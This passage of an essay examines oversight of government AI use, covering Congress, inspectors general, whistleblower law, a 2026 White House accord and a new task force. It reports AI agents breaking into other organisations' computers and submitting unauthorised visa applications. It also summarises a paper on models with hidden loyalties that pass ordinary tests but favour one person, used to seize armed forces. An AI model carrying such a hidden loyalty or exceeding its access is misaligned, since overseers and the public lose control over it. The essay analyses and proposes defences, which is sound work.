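These provisions mostly require officials to report, study and assess, and they leave the Pentagon free to decide what to build. Reports can also be classified, so a few committee members may learn about a problem they can't discuss in public. Still, officials will find it harder to grant a waiver casually if they must explain it to Congress.

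Congress is most useful as a check when its majority wants to investigate. Senator Elizabeth Warren demanded hearings after NSPM-11, according to The Next Web's *Trump orders the military to adopt AI faster*, but a senator in the minority can't force witnesses to attend. After the November elections, Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) said the new Democratic majorities would probably investigate what AI companies had done over the previous two years.

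Inspectors general investigate agencies from the inside and have access to records that outsiders don't see. In January 2025 Trump dismissed about 17 of them, including those of the Defense and Energy Departments. A judge later ruled the dismissals unlawful but did not reinstate anyone. The law also lets the defence secretary block an audit by the Pentagon's inspector general to protect sensitive operations, as long as Congress is told. Inspectors general can still catch waste and fraud, but they need unusual courage to investigate someone who can dismiss them.

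Government testing institutes know much more about AI than most auditors. Britain's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, test companies' models before release, but neither has the legal power to block a release. They are also part of the governments they would have to criticise. The British institute belongs to the same department as the Sovereign AI Unit. If a startup using the unit's money and computers produced a dangerous model, the institute's criticism would embarrass its own department.

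Other countries have fewer checks. When Motif objected to its elimination from South Korea's contest, the ministry that ran the contest dismissed the objection. South Korea's elected assembly can still question the minister. In Saudi Arabia, the crown prince chairs both the government and Humain, the state's AI company, and no elected body can block its funding.

### Who can sue, and who can speak

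Courts can compel evidence, but only after someone brings a case. Anthropic was able to sue the Pentagon because it had lost business and its reputation had suffered. People usually don't know when a secret model has searched their messages. In 2013 the US Supreme Court ruled that a group of lawyers and journalists couldn't challenge a surveillance programme because they couldn't show that the government had intercepted their messages or was certain to do so. The government can also ask judges to exclude evidence from a trial to protect state secrets.

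Lawsuits would be rarer still if the state's own employees trained the model. A private supplier is the party most likely to take the government to court, and a public laboratory that replaced it would be unlikely to do so. Argonne, for example, would not sue the Energy Department over how officials use its model.

That leaves employees. SB 53 forbids a frontier developer to punish staff for reporting a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law, but it protects only those whose job is to deal with the risk of critical incidents, and only if they report to the attorney general, a federal authority or someone with authority inside the company. An engineer who leaks to a newspaper has to rely on other laws. SB 53 already requires an anonymous reporting process with monthly updates to the employee, although the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine presents Illinois' version as an advance on California's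 law.

Government staff and contractors have some federal whistleblower protection, and can take secret matters to an inspector general or a congressional committee. They risk prison if they disclose secrets to the press. A Pentagon analyst who thinks a model is searching Americans' records illegally may therefore have to report it to an inspector general whom the president can dismiss.

### The accord and the Super Intelligence Force

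After a summer in which companies' AI agents broke into other organisations' computers, Trump chose to let AI companies police themselves. On 29 September 2026, he and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes the accord as a single page with four layers of control. Each company is to monitor its models for dangers such as hacking and biological weapons, and an internal team is to check that the monitoring works. An outside auditor and a committee of the board are then to check the company.

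The accord is voluntary. Trump has called it "morally binding", so a company that breaks it may face his displeasure but not a lawsuit.

On 4 October Trump announced a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force* (2026) names the other leaders as Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission; Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office; and Emil Michael of the Pentagon. The force reports to Trump and his chief of staff. It has no statutory authority (Stan, 2026, *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*), so it has to work through powers its members already hold.

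The force adopted its charter on 15 October. It asked the president's science advisers for a report on cybersecurity, biosecurity and control of models, but didn't discuss any new laws or rules at its first meeting (Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). It has 120 days to make recommendations, so the deadline is 1 February 2027 if the period began with Trump's announcement, or 12 February if it began with the charter.

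The task force's first case concerned Anthropic, whose AI agents had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through the State Department's website during tests between May and August. Clayton said the government immediately told Anthropic to help those affected and prevent a repeat. MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026) reports that the task force is considering mandatory incident reports and that Clayton wants companies to take responsibility for what their agents do.

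The Justice Department set up its own task force to work with Clayton's. National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* lists its targets as foreign states, criminal organisations, and people or companies involved in fraud or other unlawful conduct. The task force seems to have no mandate to look for misuse by American agencies.

Little had come of the accord by early December. Officials met the six companies on 3 December and set dates, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Each company is to have an internal team and an outside auditor by 31 December 2026. It should have minimum standards for its controls by 31 January 2027, and its board committee will "aim" to have met by then. These steps are useful if the companies take them, and the dates make it easier to notice if they don't. It is unclear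 whether the public will see the auditors' findings.

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning their own standards body, without government oversight, and hope to launch it by early 2027 (The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*).

None of these arrangements does much to check the government itself. The accord's controls apply to six companies, not to national laboratories or to the agencies that use the models. Clayton oversees intelligence agencies that buy AI. Michael, who led the Pentagon's break with Anthropic, is building the system through which companies will report incidents. He would be well placed to respond quickly to a dangerous failure, but a company in a dispute with the Pentagon would have to report its most embarrassing incidents to its opponent in that dispute.

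### When a ruler needs fewer people

Besides laws and watchdogs, a government is restrained by the fact that rulers need many people to cooperate with them, and those people sometimes refuse. In August 1991 an elite Soviet unit declined to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup against Mikhail Gorbachev collapsed. When South Korea's president declared martial law in December 2024, many soldiers carried out their orders slowly and reluctantly, and the National Assembly managed to vote down the decree within hours.

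Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that advanced AI could remove this restraint. If AI systems could do the work of soldiers, hackers, planners and civil servants, a leader would no longer have to persuade those people to go along. The argument is about future systems that match or surpass the best human experts in fields such as weapons research, strategy and cyber operations.

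"AI-Enabled Coups" describes three dangers. First, officials could openly replace people with AI systems that obey one leader, for example if a president put drones under his personal command. Second, somebody could build a secret loyalty into a model. The model might pass every ordinary test and help every user, yet favour one person's interests when it mattered. If a country's armed forces all ran on copies of it, that person could take control of them together. Third, a small group could have sole access to the best models. If a few executives or officials had the equivalent of a million expert strategists and nobody else had anything close, they could find weaknesses in a country's defences before anyone else knew to look for them.

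These risks differ across the five state roles. A government that buys a finished model must worry that the supplier has put a secret loyalty in it. There is no outside supplier if the government builds the model itself, but its leaders may be the only people with access. This is partly why Hadshar and Davidson were wary of merging the Western developers into one project.

The remedies in *AI-Enabled Coups* are aimed at both companies and governments:

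- Developers should train models to refuse to help with a coup and to follow the law rather than one person's orders. The rule has to cover the developer's own executives too.
- Independent experts should examine models for secret loyalties, which requires access to the weights, the training data and the records of who changed what.
- Developers should protect their systems well enough that neither a spy nor a senior insider can quietly alter a model.
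- Several organisations should have access to the most powerful capabilities, including the bodies that oversee the government.
- Armed forces should buy from several suppliers, so that one tampered model can't control everything.
- Developers should publish what their models can do and how they are supposed to behave.

Some existing programmes already follow parts of this list. Anyone can study Apertus for hidden loyalties, because its weights, data and code are public. The Pentagon now has eight suppliers for its classified networks, but having several suppliers is a protection only if at least one of their models would refuse an improper order. If the Pentagon requires all eight to accept the same terms and removes the same refusals, the extra suppliers add little restraint. This is a practical concern because the updated OpenAI agreement included a request for "minimal refusal rates".

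One good objection to the argument is that a ruler would still depend on many people for years after AI could plan a coup, because drones need fuel, spare parts and mechanics, and power stations need engineers. Another is that open-weight models give similar abilities to parliaments, newspapers and opposition parties, though these groups don't have drones.

The first remedy also has a drawback. A model that judges whether orders are lawful will sometimes judge wrongly, and an enemy might learn to trick it into refusing a legitimate order during a battle. Soldiers make such mistakes too, but they don't all make the same one at once, as copies of a model might. I find the argument convincing as a reason to keep people in positions where they can refuse orders, but much less convincing as a forecast. Nobody has seen AI of this kind in use, so the paper can't establish how likely such a coup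 is.

### Should companies or governments set the limits?

If a model can refuse orders, whoever decides which ones gains some power over the armed forces. Supporters of the Pentagon's position say the elected government should decide, because voters can remove a president or a member of Congress but not the chief executive of Anthropic. A company may also have foreign shareholders, and it can change its principles when its business changes. Armed forces with twenty suppliers could face twenty different moral codes, and an officer planning a rescue wouldn't have time to read them all.

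Older weapons provide a precedent. A company that sells a fighter aircraft doesn't choose the aircraft's targets. If it thinks a war is wrong, it can refuse to sell, campaign or wait for the next election, but it can't intervene during a mission. I think the Pentagon is right that no supplier should have a veto over an operation already under way.

Anthropic, however, asked for two limits to be written into the contract beforehand. A company that refuses to sell a product for a particular use isn't taking command of the army. The government remained free to buy elsewhere, and did. A supplier also knows things about its model that a general doesn't, such as how often it misidentifies people, so its warning that the model isn't reliable enough to fire a weapon deserves some weight.

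The case for elected governments is weakest where the elected legislature hasn't made a decision. The limits of a contract for "all lawful uses" then depend on how the executive interprets the law. From 2006 the National Security Agency collected records of most Americans' phone calls under a secret interpretation of a surveillance law. A secret court had approved the programme, and the public didn't learn of the interpretation until Edward Snowden leaked it in 2013. In 2015 a federal appeals court ruled that the law had never authorised the programme. Until then, officials could have told any supplier in good faith that it was lawful.

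The limits companies set are a poor substitute for legislation, though. They last only as long as the company is willing to lose the contract, and they don't exist if the state trains its own model. NSPM-11 has made them harder to insist on. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*, one contributor wants the government to use its purchasing to manage the risks of AI and avoid capture by a few firms. That would help hold the companies to account, but the purchasing departments belong to the same executive that uses the models, so they are not an independent check on it.

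Congress could settle the two disputed uses itself by defining when a weapon may fire without a person's decision and by requiring a warrant before an agency uses AI to build a profile of an American from records it has bought. It could also make agencies log what officials ask their models to do, and give an inspector outside the chain of command the right to read the log. These rules would apply to Claude, ChatGPT and any model that government scientists trained themselves.
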